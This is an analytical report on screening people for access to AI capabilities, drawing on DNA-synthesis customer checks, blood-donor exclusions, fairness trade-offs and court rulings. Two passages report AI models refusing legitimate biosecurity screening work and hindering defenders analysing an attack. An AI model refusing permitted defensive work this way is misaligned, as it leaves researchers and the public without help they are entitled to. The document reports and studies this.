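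The company running the check can also make mistakes. When a fault in its verification process led OpenAI to withdraw some Daybreak Blue approvals, those users had to reapply under the current requirements, which could be stricter than those they first met. For a user who depends on the program, losing approval this way has the same effect as a false exclusion. The fault could also have caused false admissions if it let people in without a proper check. OpenAI did not explain in its notice what the fault was, how many accounts it affected, or whether it had let in anyone who should have been refused.

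### Tests of companies that sell DNA

DNA companies usually screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking whether the customer is legitimate, especially if the sequence could be dangerous. Checking the customer costs far more. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of £73 for orders already flagged as potentially dangerous, compared with 53 pence for checking the sequence. The paper tested whether AI could do some of the work of checking customers.

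One study paired each of 41 real researchers from around the world with an imaginary order for a sensitive sequence. Human screeners and five AI models had to confirm each customer's employer, what kind of institution it was and who owned the email address. They also searched sanctions lists and looked for relevant earlier research. The humans judged correctly whether to raise a concern 89.0 percent of the time, and the best AI model did so 90.2 percent of the time. The study was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten percentage points. The AI-assisted process cost $1.18 per customer, including a human review, compared with $14.04 for people working without AI.

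Two of the study's own authors did the human screening instead of professionals, so the comparison may make the AI look better than it is. The models also date from before November 2025, and current ones may do better. The study could not test several others, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they kept refusing the task on biosecurity grounds. As at Hugging Face, safeguards against misuse hindered people who were trying to prevent it.

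More importantly, all 41 customers were genuine, so the 90 percent accuracy doesn't measure how many dishonest customers a screener would catch. Acelas and colleagues also ran a small trial with an invented customer. Most of the AI models noticed most of the warning signs, but a majority were still deceived on an important point. The researchers recommend that a human decide on each order.

Other researchers have tested the companies by placing orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which most of the companies approached were willing to supply material that the researchers thought should have caused concern. The industry's main association replied that the test was misleading because the companies had screened both the sequences and the customers correctly, and knew that the orders were connected with prominent university laboratories.

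The dispute shows a general problem with such tests. A responsible researcher who places a suspicious order is usually a legitimate customer, so a company that recognizes her and fills the order may have made the right decision. The US standards agency, NIST, faced the same ambiguity when it ordered harmless fragments of viral DNA. Its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* reports that companies followed up on most of the orders before filling them, but filled a few without asking questions. Those companies might have done no screening, judged the sequences safe, or known who NIST was.

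A better test would use invented customers, with the cooperation of the authorities. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* outlines such a test, in which a team creates both sequences and customer profiles and submits them through companies' normal ordering systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that several unpublished studies confirm that screening across the industry is inadequate against determined people.

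Sequence screening is much easier to measure. Since August 2025, NIST has given companies a monthly set of 1,000 sequences, including 200 they should flag and 200 they should pass. In July 2026, the typical company flagged about 97 percent of the dangerous ones. Blood services likewise know far more about the accuracy of their laboratory tests than about the honesty of their donors. To get similar evidence about its identity checks, an AI company would have to keep testing them with invented applicants, including some designed to look like people it should refuse.

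### Are weak checks still worth having?

A check that some attackers can beat may still stop others from trying. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that people underrate customer screening because they consider only whether it blocks bad orders, when deterrence and monitoring matter at least as much. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Because thieves could not tell which cars had one, car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars carried the device.

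IFP also modelled how an attacker might respond to different levels of DNA screening. When few companies screened, adding a few more made almost no difference, because an attacker could go elsewhere. The benefits grew quickly once more than half of companies screened, and IFP set a target of 80 percent. These results depend on assumptions about how attackers behave. IFP knows of no bioweapon ever built from synthetic DNA, so nobody can check those assumptions against past cases or measure whether screening reduces attacks.

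The argument applies to AI with some changes. Unlike a hidden LoJack transmitter, an AI program's identification requirement is public, but attackers can't see how closely the company monitors them afterwards. A verified identity makes that monitoring more threatening, because investigators can trace a suspicious conversation to a person and not just to an email address. But identity checks won't deter someone who uses another person's account or lives in a country that won't prosecute them. They also do little if an equally capable model is available without a check, so deterrence is strongest for capabilities that only a few companies offer.

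Identity checks also raise costs for attackers, especially those who need many accounts. If a convincing false identity costs an extra $100, someone who needs one account may hardly notice, but an operation that needs 5,000 would pay an extra $500,000. Identity checks are therefore probably better at stopping large-scale copying of a model or mass fraud than at stopping one careful person who wants help with a weapon.

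Attribution, finding out who was responsible after an attack, requires good records. Members of the DNA companies' main association keep their screening results for at least eight years. An investigator could use them to trace a pathogen to an order and then to a customer. Even a customer using a false identity can leave useful traces, such as a payment or a delivery address. But attribution comes too late for the first victims, and that matters far more in a pandemic than in the theft of a database.

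### Which evidence is hard to fake?

Evidence distinguishes honest applicants from impostors when it is much harder for impostors to produce. Both can write a project description in an hour. An honest virologist who has published research for ten years can submit that record with no extra work, but an impostor would have to spend ten years building one or pass off someone else's as their own.

An institution's word is strong evidence because it draws on knowledge that outsiders lack. On the customer forms that Carter and colleagues discuss, a biosafety officer can sign for a project, so the DNA company doesn't have to judge the planned use itself. But some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, and companies often struggle to reach the right official. For unfamiliar institutions, the guidance calls for at least two other signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration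 and official permission to work with biological materials.

An institution can also be wrong about its own staff. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that a malicious person may work inside a legitimate institution. It considers letting only holders of a government licence buy synthetic DNA, but concludes that this would severely restrict the market. A licence would make the evidence about buyers more uniform and harder to forge, but it would not reveal a scientist's intentions.

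A track record is useful mainly when it fits the request. A DNA company can check whether a customer's past work explains why she would order a particular sequence, and an AI company can do the same when someone requests an exploit. The evidence is weakest for people at the start of their careers. Acelas and colleagues recruited only researchers with a public record and expect screening to be less accurate for students, technicians and new companies. Even simple signs can mislead. Carter and colleagues heard from DNA companies that researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, which a screener elsewhere might find suspicious.

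Conduct over time is harder to fake than a document because an impostor has to keep up the pretence, and each month of it takes more time and adds to the record. A patient impostor can still succeed, as can one who steals an account, since it comes with its owner's good history.

A clean history can also make reviewers too trusting. Debrah and colleagues and the earlier English studies found PrEP in the blood of 20 men with syphilis, six of whom were repeat blood donors. Under UK guidance, DNA companies should ask their customers for updated information every 18 months, which may be often enough for a laboratory whose work changes slowly. An AI account can pass to someone else in a day, so a company would need to watch for sudden changes in behaviour and ask for proof of identity again when it saw one.

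## Which approach is fairer, and to whom?

Every screening rule turns away some people who would have done no harm. When a rule lets a dangerous person through, patients and victims of crime suffer. Whether a rule is fair depends on how the complaints of these two groups compare.

### The excluded donor's complaint

Men who have sex with men often object that blood services judge them by what other men do. *Why men who have sex with men in New Zealand* quotes one who felt "resentment for becoming ineligible despite practicing safe sex", and another who said the exclusion made him feel "dirty and second class". *Gay and bisexual men's views on reforming blood donation policy in Canada* reports interviews with 47 men in the country's three largest cities. Most opposed any waiting period aimed at sex between men, and thought a policy was fair if it was the "same for everyone".

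Schauer has a mild version of this complaint about his car insurance, but nobody thinks less of him because of his premium. In *Facing Difficult but Unavoidable Choices*, a report for the Dutch blood service Sanquin, Pierik and Verweij point out that excluding men who have sex with men from donating blood reinforces a stereotype of gay men as carriers of disease.

### The patient's answer

Patients can reply that they never chose the risk. Someone bleeding after a road accident can't question the donor, and people with some blood disorders depend on strangers' blood for years. According to Pierik and Verweij, nearly half of Dutch haemophilia patients died of AIDS because of contaminated donor blood. The European Haemophilia Consortium argues that nobody should treat donor rules as "primarily an issue of social policy, fairness or equality", and that patients' safety always comes first.

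On this view, a rejected donor loses the chance to do a good deed, while an infected patient gets a lifelong illness. The Advocate General who advised the EU's Court of Justice on a French case wrote that giving blood "is not, in itself, a right". In *The ethics of ordinary and exact justification in blood donation deferral categories*, Blankschaen (2018) defends the 12-month American rule on empirical grounds and argues that objections based on donors' rights fail.

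Some people reject any increase in risk, however small. *Should Men who have sex with Men be allowed to donate blood*, an Israeli review, cites a Canadian study that called a one-year waiting period an unethical transfer of risk from one social group to another. When Canada later accepted men after five years without sex with a man, the worst-case estimate was one HIV-contaminated unit every 1,072 years. If blood services applied the objection literally, they couldn't recruit anyone even slightly riskier than their present donors, whatever their orientation. Patients have a strong claim to be protected from added risk, but that claim has to depend on the size of the risk.

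Pierik and Verweij accept that patients' right to health can justify treating men who have sex with men differently as blood donors. But they want society to decide how much residual risk it will tolerate, and they would choose a less discriminatory rule that stays below that level even if a stricter rule would be slightly safer. They estimate that if the Netherlands stopped asking donors about sex altogether, the risk of HIV would rise from one infection in 6 to 8 million donations to one in 1 to 3 million. One patient would then catch HIV every three or four years instead of every 20 to 30.

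They doubt that these numbers justify the four-month exclusion the Netherlands then had. They think it would be defensible either to ask only MSM detailed questions about sex or to ask nobody. A later article by Pierik and colleagues, *Facing difficult but unavoidable choices* (2022), argues that neither the British policy of questioning everyone nor the new Dutch policy of questioning MSM is the most reasonable. The remaining option it considers is to drop the questions about sex and rely on other safeguards, chiefly laboratory tests. Having weighed patients' rights against donors', these scholars do not favor the category rule.

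### The same questions, with unequal effects

When the FDA changed its blood donation rules in 2023, it said the questions would be "the same for every donor". A survey from New Zealand shows that identical questions can still exclude one group far more often than another.

Saxton and colleagues surveyed men who have sex with men in New Zealand between April and August 2022. From 2,877 responses, they estimated that 13 percent of the men could give blood under the three-month rule, 37 percent under the UK's questions and 41 percent under Canada's, which New Zealand adopted four years later. The UK figure is lower than Canada's because the UK also asks about drug use during sex. That question alone would exclude 18.2 percent of the men, but most of them would fail another question anyway. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers recruited partly through dating apps and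 pornography sites and so reached men who were more sexually active than average.

Of the men eligible under the old rule, 94.2 percent had no regular male partner, while 62.6 percent of the newly eligible men were in a monogamous relationship with a man. The newly eligible were also more likely to know their HIV status, since only 14.4 percent had never taken an HIV test, compared with 34.4 percent of the men eligible under the old rule. But the change helped some men more than others. The newly eligible were more often university-educated than the men already eligible (57.7 against 49.6 percent), and fewer belonged to an ethnic group other than European (22.8 against 30.6 percent).

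Even under the Canadian questions, 59 percent of the men could not donate. The most common obstacle was anal sex with a casual partner, which 51.1 percent reported. Saxton and colleagues did not survey heterosexuals, but in Canada, before the questions changed, 0.86 percent of blood donors reported anal sex with a new partner or several partners. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the New Zealand survey covered six months instead of three and blood donors are a fairly cautious group, but those differences would hardly explain an almost sixtyfold gap. A question can therefore exclude half of one group and very few of another without mentioning sexual orientation.

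Blood services have a medical reason for asking the question, and they turn a man away because of something he did himself, so his complaint is weaker than it was under the old rule. But a man who always uses condoms can still fairly say that they ignore the precaution he took.

PrEP users have a different complaint. In the survey, 23.5 percent of the men would have to wait to give blood because they had recently taken PrEP, which protects them from HIV. They bear the burden of a limitation in laboratory tests, which can miss an early infection in someone on PrEP. It would be worse to shift that burden to patients, who can't do anything about it. Blood services still owe PrEP users an explanation, and 72.7 percent of the men surveyed did not know about the rule.

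Pierik and Verweij object to asking all blood donors the same questions, but from the opposite direction. In the Netherlands, about one in 750 men who have sex with men (MSM) is diagnosed with HIV each year, compared with one in 75,500 heterosexuals. Unprotected sex with a new partner is therefore much riskier for a man whose partners are men. They compare this to crossing the road on a red light, which is more dangerous downtown at rush hour than in a suburb at two in the morning. If staff take the difference into account, they again treat MSM differently, but if they ignore it, they must set aside their own expertise and refuse many heterosexuals who pose almost no risk.

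They also feared that the second option would cause blood shortages. American experience suggests the loss would be smaller than they feared, since the blood collector Vitalant turned away only about 0.1 percent of donors for having anal sex with a new partner or several partners.

### Why a screen can't be fair in every sense

The red-light argument is an example of a general problem with screening. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that two reasonable standards of fairness usually conflict when groups have different base rates. One standard is equal error rates, meaning that harmless people are equally likely to be refused in every group, and dangerous people are equally likely to get through. The other is calibration, meaning that a given result implies the same probability of danger in every group.

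Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each apply for access to an AI model. Group A includes 100 dangerous people and group B includes 20. (Real base rates would be far lower, but these keep the numbers readable.) In both groups, the screen refuses 80 percent of the dangerous applicants and 10 percent of the harmless ones. The first two columns of figures show the result. The last column shows what would have to change in group B for its refused applicants to be as likely to be dangerous as those in group A.

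| | Group A | Group B, with equal error rates | Group B, with equally meaningful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people refused | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Harmless people refused | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 | 18 of 980 |
| Harmless person's chance of refusal | 10% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Share of refused people who are dangerous | 47% | 14% | 47% |

With equal error rates, six out of seven people refused in group B are harmless, compared with about half in group A. Group B has fewer dangerous people to catch but slightly more harmless ones to refuse by mistake, so a larger share of the refusals in group B are mistakes. The company can correct this by treating group B more leniently, but then a harmless member of group A is more than five times as likely to be refused as a harmless member of group B. In general, a company can satisfy both standards only if the base rates are equal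 or the screen makes no mistakes.

A harmless applicant in group A would prefer equal error rates, because then her group's higher base rate doesn't make her more likely to be wrongly rejected. Someone who has to act on the result, such as an employer who learns that an applicant failed, would want calibration. Potential victims care mainly about how many dangerous people get through in total, which is 24 under both versions of the screen.

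An AI company can't fully test its screening against either standard, because it doesn't know the base rate in any group. It could still measure how often known legitimate users from different countries or types of employer fail its checks.

### The exclusion of Haitian blood donors

Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers spoke informally of a "4H club" of people at higher risk, which *Addressing Future Epidemics* lists as homosexual men, haemophiliacs, heroin users and Haitians. Haitians were the only nationality on the list. In February 1990 the FDA told blood banks to refuse anyone who was born in or had emigrated from Haiti or sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Roanoke Times' *Haitian Blood-Donor Ban Draws Protests* (1990). As worded, the rule applied even to a donor who had arrived as a baby, regardless of how she had lived since.

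According to POZ's *Proud of Our Blood*, the FDA reasoned that heterosexual sex accounted for most cases in certain poor urban areas and that the population concerned was too large to screen. Questions about drug use or sex between men would not identify these donors, so the agency used origin instead.

"Dirty blood" is a grave insult in Haiti. After a college blood drive in New York State turned away several Haitian students, they joined churches, radio stations and newspapers to organize a protest. On 20 April 1990, more than 50,000 people marched from Brooklyn to New York's City Hall. By that evening, an FDA committee had advised against the ban on Haitian donors. It is hard to tell how much the committee's advice owed to the protest and how much to the evidence.

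The FDA's *Revised Recommendations for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) Transmission* (1992) replaced the agency's earlier instructions and no longer mentioned Haiti. The FDA temporarily kept the restriction on people from sub-Saharan Africa because blood banks did not yet routinely test for HIV-2, a second type of the virus. It told them to drop the restriction when they began testing, by 1 June 1992 at the latest. American surveillance had found only 32 cases of HIV-2. The FDA also told staff to focus "on behavior and not on stereotypes", but still excluded any man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977.

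The National Institutes of Health's *Protest over U.S. Food and Drug Administration ban on Haitian blood donations* acknowledges that the government "wrongly labeled" Haitian origin as a risk factor. *Bon bagay (good stuff)* says the association with AIDS added to the prejudice Haitians already faced and led people to believe that nearly all of them had the disease. The stigma therefore affected Haitians who had never wanted to give blood. A rule about foreign nationals, such as the American order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, can likewise cast suspicion on people who never use the models.

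### What two European courts required

In 2009 a doctor in Metz refused Geoffrey Léger's blood donation because French law permanently excluded men who had had sex with men. In its *Judgment in Case C-528/13* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a ban might be lawful, but only if current and reliable data showed that the group was at high risk of severe infections, and neither effective tests nor a less burdensome method could protect patients well enough. The Court also asked whether a questionnaire and an interview could identify risky behaviour more accurately than the ban.

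The Court left it to the French court to apply this test. French figures suggested that the rate of HIV infection among men who have sex with men was 200 times the rate among heterosexuals, but the Court wanted the French judges to check whether the data were still relevant. Tryfonidou (2015), a law scholar, called the ruling disappointing and thought the Court could be faulted for not doing enough to protect gay and bisexual people. The test at least allows a lawful ban to become unlawful as laboratory techniques improve.

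Fairness depends heavily on who has to produce the missing evidence. In 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the 12-month rule that had replaced the permanent ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men (MSM). The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Drelon v. France* (2022) sets out its reasons. The French judges noted that nobody had data on how well donors would comply with a shorter wait, and that donors might find closer questions about sex intrusive. They also cited an analysis of regular donors who tested positive for HIV between 2011 and 2013, 62 percent of whom were MSM who had given blood despite the ban. That figure supports concern about the risk, but it also shows that the ban worked poorly.

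The Conseil d'État thus treated uncertainty as a reason to keep the restriction. But unless a country tries a narrower rule, it has to rely on results from elsewhere to learn how its donors would respond. Pierik and Verweij compare excessive caution of this kind to wearing water wings for life, which prevents drowning but also stops people from learning to swim properly.

The Drelon case was decided on privacy grounds. In 2004 Laurent Drelon tried to give blood in Paris and refused to say whether he had ever had sex with a man. The blood service turned him away and marked his record with the code it used for men who had. Two years later it refused him again because of the code, and a copy of his data showed that the exclusion would last until 2278. In 2016 he brought recent tests that showed no HIV or hepatitis C, but the old entry still counted against him.

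The European Court of Human Rights' *Collection and retention, by the French blood donation service (EFS)* (2022) explains why France violated Drelon's right to respect for private life. The Court accepted that a blood service needs to keep sensitive data about donors. But the entry about Drelon rested on speculation, and France had not shown that it kept the data only as long as necessary. The service could have recorded that he declined to answer, which would have been reason enough to refuse him. The Court awarded him €3,000 in damages, plus costs. It did not decide whether excluding men who have sex with men was discriminatory, because he had complained too late about the early refusals and the 12-month rule was not yet in force when he tried again in 2016.

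By then France had changed its rules. Since a March 2022 decree, it no longer treats sexual orientation as a reason to refuse a blood donor, so blood services may not collect data about it, according to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case*.

### Who bears the cost of screening AI users?

The patient's argument also applies to AI, since people whose records are stolen by an extortionist did not choose the risk either. But it supports restrictions less clearly, because potential victims have an interest in letting defenders in as well as keeping attackers out. When a blood service turns away a harmless donor, another donor can usually replace the blood, but if an AI company turns away a security researcher, the flaw she would have found may stay open, leaving the public less safe. Hugging Face's staff had this problem when commercial models refused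 to help them analyse an attack.

Independent researchers lose most from the way companies assess individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve exploit writing mainly for organizations, and OpenAI's main biology program requires applications to come from institutions. A freelancer may have the same skills and intentions as an employee of a large firm, but no employer to vouch for her. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) adds that each provider reviews applicants separately, so they have to disclose the same documents to each one. A company with a legal department can handle the repeated paperwork more easily than a person working alone.

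Anthropic doesn't consider people in unsupported countries at all, so a programmer in Kabul can't overcome the regional rule with a clean record, references or a passport. Other people are eligible to apply but can't meet the requirements. Anthropic's cyber program requires a physical government document, and OpenAI requires a hardware key as well. These requirements aren't based on nationality or wealth, but like the questions to blood donors, they can exclude some groups much more often than others. Refugees, for example, may have lost their papers, and a hardware key can be hard to buy in some countries.

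People who pass screening give up some privacy. Techzine reports that Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets the company store a scan of a consumer's identity document, a photo or video, and a template of the person's facial geometry. Some jurisdictions class the template as biometric data. It is more sensitive than a password because people can't replace their faces after a leak. The policy states that the checks help to "keep our services safe and secure", but it doesn't explain what triggers a check.

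Pierik and Verweij argue that intimate questions to blood donors don't violate privacy, because donating is voluntary. This argument is less convincing for AI, since a penetration tester whose competitors all use these models may lose work if she refuses to be screened. Pierik and Verweij also say that such questions must be necessary and no more intrusive than they have to be, that the person must understand the reason for them, and that the setting must be safe and confidential. Anthropic falls short on explaining the reason, because it describes only vaguely when it checks identity.

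A company may have good reason to refuse advanced access to someone who won't scan her face, but the Drelon ruling also suggests that it should record only that she declined. Marking her as a suspected criminal or as a resident of a banned country would repeat the French blood service's mistake. Drelon could find out what was in his record by asking for a copy, but OpenAI's support staff can't tell rejected applicants the details behind a decision, so an applicant may never learn that an error caused the rejection.

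In April OpenAI hoped that objective checks would spare it from deciding who gets to defend themselves. Helton, who went through Anthropic's process that month, found that it "wasn't exactly robust". If he is right, honest users were giving up time and privacy for little protection. He also compares these programs with American banking law, which makes banks answerable for what criminals do with their accounts, and wonders whether AI companies want safety or legal cover. If they want legal cover, they have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, since a company loses only one subscription by wrongly refusing a researcher but could be sued for admitting a criminal.

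### Sponsors, appeals and reusable credentials

Someone without an employer could instead have a sponsor. A professional association, or the foundation behind an open-source project, could vouch for a freelancer whose work it knows, much as universities vouch for biologists. The sponsor would need something to lose, or its word would mean little. But if the company asked sponsors to promise to cover its costs when a user breaks the terms, as OpenAI asks of research institutions, a small foundation probably couldn't afford to sponsor anyone. Suspending the sponsor's right to recommend people would be a more realistic penalty.

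Appeals can correct mistakes that sponsors can't. Anthropic lets people whose accounts it has banned appeal, and lets failed applicants to its cyber program try again after seven days. A second application helps little if the applicant doesn't know what was wrong with the first. Companies have reason to keep their detection methods secret, but they could still name the general problem, such as an unreadable document or inconsistent claims about an employer. In disputed cases, someone who had no part in the original decision could review the full file.

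At a hackathon in April 2026, Chew built a prototype of a reusable credential for users of biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. A human reviewer examines the applicant once and approves particular kinds of work. The applicant then receives a digitally signed credential with an expiry date. When she presents it to an AI company or DNA supplier, the provider's software checks the signature, whether the provider trusts the issuer, and whether the credential is still valid, belongs to her and covers her request. The provider then applies its own rules. It sees a pseudonym and the approved scope of work, but not her passport or the reviewer's notes.

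The design also lets reviewers accept alternative evidence from people with unusual careers, and reviewers are meant to approve a narrower range of work for these applicants instead of rejecting them automatically. The software that helps reviewers isn't allowed to use nationality, ethnicity or religion. In tests, the prototype handled all eight invented applicants as intended, including an independent researcher and a laboratory in a poorer country. Chew acknowledges that this doesn't show it would classify real applicants correctly, and that a credential can't rule out coercion or a later change in the holder's behaviour.

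A shared credential would save honest researchers repeated checks, but it would also spread mistakes. Today, if one company wrongly refuses a researcher, she can still try another. If every company relied on the same credential, a wrongful revocation would shut her out everywhere, much as Drelon's code stayed with him from one visit to the next. Even a technical fault could have this effect, because the prototype rejects any credential it can't confirm is still valid. A shared system would therefore need a faster and more independent appeal process than any single company does.

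Chew also calls for regular audits of whether some groups fare worse than others. An auditor could put researchers known to be legitimate through the screening process, drawing them from different countries and types of employer, and compare how often each group is refused. This would directly measure a harmless applicant's chance of refusal, and the auditor would not need to know how many attackers each group contains.

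## When is a blanket restriction justified, and what evidence should end it?

A company has to pay for audits, appeals and human reviewers, and the cost of review recurs with every new applicant. A ban costs very little to apply once written. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) works out when that saving is worthwhile.

### Rules and standards

Kaplow calls a law a *rule* if lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. He calls it a *standard* if its content is settled afterwards, as when a court decides whether a particular driver broke a law to "drive at a reasonable speed". A rule takes more work to create because lawmakers have to choose the right limit in advance, while a standard takes more work to use because drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to decide each case afresh.

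Rules save money when similar cases come up often. Suppose an AI company spends $200,000 working out precise requirements for access, and each application then costs $1 to process. If reviewers instead judged every application on its merits, each would cost $50. The rules cost less overall once about 4,100 people have applied.

A rule can also be more reliable than a reviewer's judgment. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a project sounds legitimate, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether a firm has been registered for a year. Applicants also can't persuade a reviewer to waive the requirement, although they can learn from a published rule exactly which document to forge.

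A blanket ban and the questionnaire that blood donors answer are both rules, but the ban is simpler. Kaplow treats the choice between simple and complex laws as separate from the choice between rules and standards. Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence for penetration testing firms is a fairly complex rule. Its Specialized Access tier works more like a standard, since Anthropic examines each organization in depth and sets no target for how long that takes. This fits Kaplow's reasoning, because few teams need to attack power grids, their circumstances differ, and a mistake could do great damage. When a ban catches too many harmless people, the rule is usually too simple. A company can often fix that by writing a more detailed rule, without giving its reviewers broad discretion.

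### Five conditions that favor a ban

A blanket restriction does better than individual screening when:

Harm from attackers whom screening would admit + cost of screening > value of the legitimate use that screening would allow

Suppose 10,000 professionals would each gain $1,000 from a capability, and screening costs $100 per person. A ban would give up $10 million in benefits and save $1 million in screening, so it is worthwhile only if the attackers who would pass screening would do more than $9 million of damage. If only 100 professionals need the capability, the break-even figure drops to $90,000. Little legitimate use is therefore one condition that favors a ban.

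A blanket restriction is also justified when no test can separate dangerous applicants from harmless ones. Without one, the company pays for screening and still admits attackers as readily as anyone else. Checks that attackers pass easily have the same effect, but the company may not notice because it believes it has a working test.

Having *little time* matters because a company that discovers a serious flaw on Friday can't build a review process by Monday. Finally, *irreversible harm* removes the chance to learn from mistakes. A company can admit people, watch them and ban those who commit fraud, but that approach doesn't work if the first mistake starts an epidemic.

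Totals can understate how much a restriction affects legitimate users, because the affected queries come disproportionately from a few professions. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, calculates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of a company's queries. He considers this a minimal burden, but a virologist might meet the restriction every few minutes.

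Most of these conditions can change within a few years. Somebody may invent a test, build the review process or find new legitimate uses. A ban that was justified when a company adopted it can therefore stop being justified.

### Donors who had lived in Britain

Blood services faced several of these conditions in 1999. Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people probably caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. In August 1999 the FDA told blood centres to refuse anyone who had spent six months or more in the UK between 1980 and 1996. According to America's Blood Centers (2020), the United States adopted this geographic exclusion because no licensed test could detect vCJD in donated blood. Asking donors better questions would not have helped much, since infected people felt well for years and could not know which meal had infected them.

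US Surgeon General David Satcher (1999) explained the reasoning nine days later in *Blood Safety*. Doctors knew of only 43 cases. If the disease took five years to appear, as it does in cattle, there might be fewer than 500 in total, but a longer incubation period could mean far more. Nobody knew whether people without symptoms could pass the disease on through their blood.

Forty-one of the 43 patients had lived in the UK for at least ten years, so a six-month limit covered many people at much lower risk. Officials chose that limit knowing roughly how many donations it would eliminate. The FDA's advisers had proposed an exclusion in December 1998 but wanted an estimate of the lost donations before anyone acted on the proposal. Six months later, the blood industry estimated that a one-year limit would eliminate 1.5 percent of donations and a six-month limit 2.2 percent.

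Later rules excluded more donors. In 2002 the FDA cut the limit on time spent in the UK to three months and added exclusions for time spent elsewhere in Europe. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* estimated that about 5 percent of donors might be lost, and up to 10 percent in large coastal cities. To protect supplies, the agency phased in the changes, starting with those that would provide 82 percent of the additional risk reduction. The rules eventually excluded an estimated 4.4 million veterans, service members and civilians who had been stationed in Europe, according to AABB News (2022). A Canadian study estimated that similar rules there had turned away 54,405 donors, more than 26,000 of whom had given blood before.

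The exclusion met two of the conditions for a blanket restriction, because there was no usable test and the harm was irreversible. In 1999 officials also had reason to hurry. But the exclusion never met the condition of blocking little legitimate use, and each extension blocked more, so it was important to find out whether the danger was as large as officials had feared.

### What replaced the missing test

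In 2020 the FDA dropped the blood donor exclusions for most of Europe and for American military bases there, but kept those for the UK, France and Ireland. It used a model that ranked countries by their share of the possible exposure. Some country will always rank first, however small the danger. According to FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2022), the model did not estimate how many patients would catch vCJD from a transfusion, or how many the exclusion would save.

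The agency needed evidence about the absolute risk, and most of it came from Britain. Investigators there had found that 18 people with vCJD had given blood, and had traced 67 patients who received it. Four of the 67 had probably caught the infection from the transfusion. Three died of vCJD, and the fourth died without symptoms of it but had abnormal prion protein, the mark of the disease, in the spleen. Officials had therefore been right in 1999 to suspect that blood could carry vCJD. About one recipient in 17 had probably been infected, so the danger from an infected donor was considerable.

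But infected donors seemed to be rare. British cases peaked at 28 in 2000 and declined after that, with the last two deaths in 2013 and 2016. Blood services had also begun to filter out white blood cells, which reduces the risk of transmission. The three deaths followed transfusions of unfiltered red cells between 1996 and 1999, whereas American blood services now filter 97 percent of red cell units.

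British advisers had also modelled the effect of ending the UK's own precautions, which included importing plasma for some patients. They predicted one or two additional cases from plasma over the next 50 years. The UK ended those precautions in 2021. The FDA checked the British models, reasoned that the risk from France and Ireland would be even lower, and dropped the remaining geographic exclusions in May 2022.

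The FDA readmitted the whole group because the group's average risk turned out to be tiny, even though none of this evidence helps a nurse tell an infected donor from a healthy one. A ban can therefore end without individual assessment replacing it, and the safeguard that makes this possible may be elsewhere in the system, as filtering was.

Some scientists still have doubts. A survey of 32,441 appendixes removed in Britain found abnormal prion protein in 16, which suggests that about one in 2,000 people there may carry the infection without symptoms. Rontard, Mikol and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous transfusion risk linked to variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, think such surveys could miss carriers. They studied 27 macaques that had fallen ill after exposure to BSE or vCJD prions. Ten had an unusual form of disease, and seven of those ten showed no abnormal protein in their lymphoid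 organs, the kind of tissue the surveys examine. Four of the 27 had received filtered blood, so filtering does not protect completely. The study can't show how often filtering fails, because every animal in the group was already ill. Rontard and colleagues warn against basing decisions about donors on case counts alone, and report that blood services still have no validated test.

Forecasts of future cases have fallen. In 2010, researchers forecast a median of 390 further cases in the UK. In *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) put the average at 2.7, with a 48 percent chance of none and up to 65 cases in a pessimistic scenario. They also note that some of the abnormal appendixes came from people sampled before BSE appeared or born after food controls began, so it isn't clear what the survey measured. The evidence favors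 the FDA's decision, though the disease can take decades to appear and Roberts and colleagues recommend periodic reassessment.

The FDA could perhaps have acted sooner. Satcher had promised regular reviews, and the agency's expert committee on these diseases met between 1995 and 2015. The FDA closed the committee in 2016, when it had few issues left to consider, but the exclusion of people who had lived in Britain continued for another six years.

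### When checks cost more than the customer is worth

Blanket exclusion can also return after an organization officially adopts individual assessment. Banks are supposed to judge the risk of each customer, but some close the accounts of whole classes of customers, such as money transfer firms or charities working abroad. Bankers call this *de-risking*. The Money Services Business Association's *AMLA Department of the Treasury's De-Risking Strategy* (2023) reproduces the US Treasury's definition of the practice as ending or restricting relationships "indiscriminately with broad categories of clients". The Treasury considers it inconsistent with the risk-based approach central to American anti-money-laundering rules.

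An invented example shows why a bank might still close the accounts of all its money transfer firms. Each firm earns the bank $2,000 a year, and checking it properly costs $1,500. Each year, one firm in 1,000 launders money that the check misses, and the bank is fined $1 million, which adds an expected cost of $1,000 per firm. The bank therefore loses an average of $500 a year on each firm and closes all their accounts, although 999 in 1,000 are honest. An honest firm can't keep its account by offering more evidence, because examining it would add to the bank's costs.

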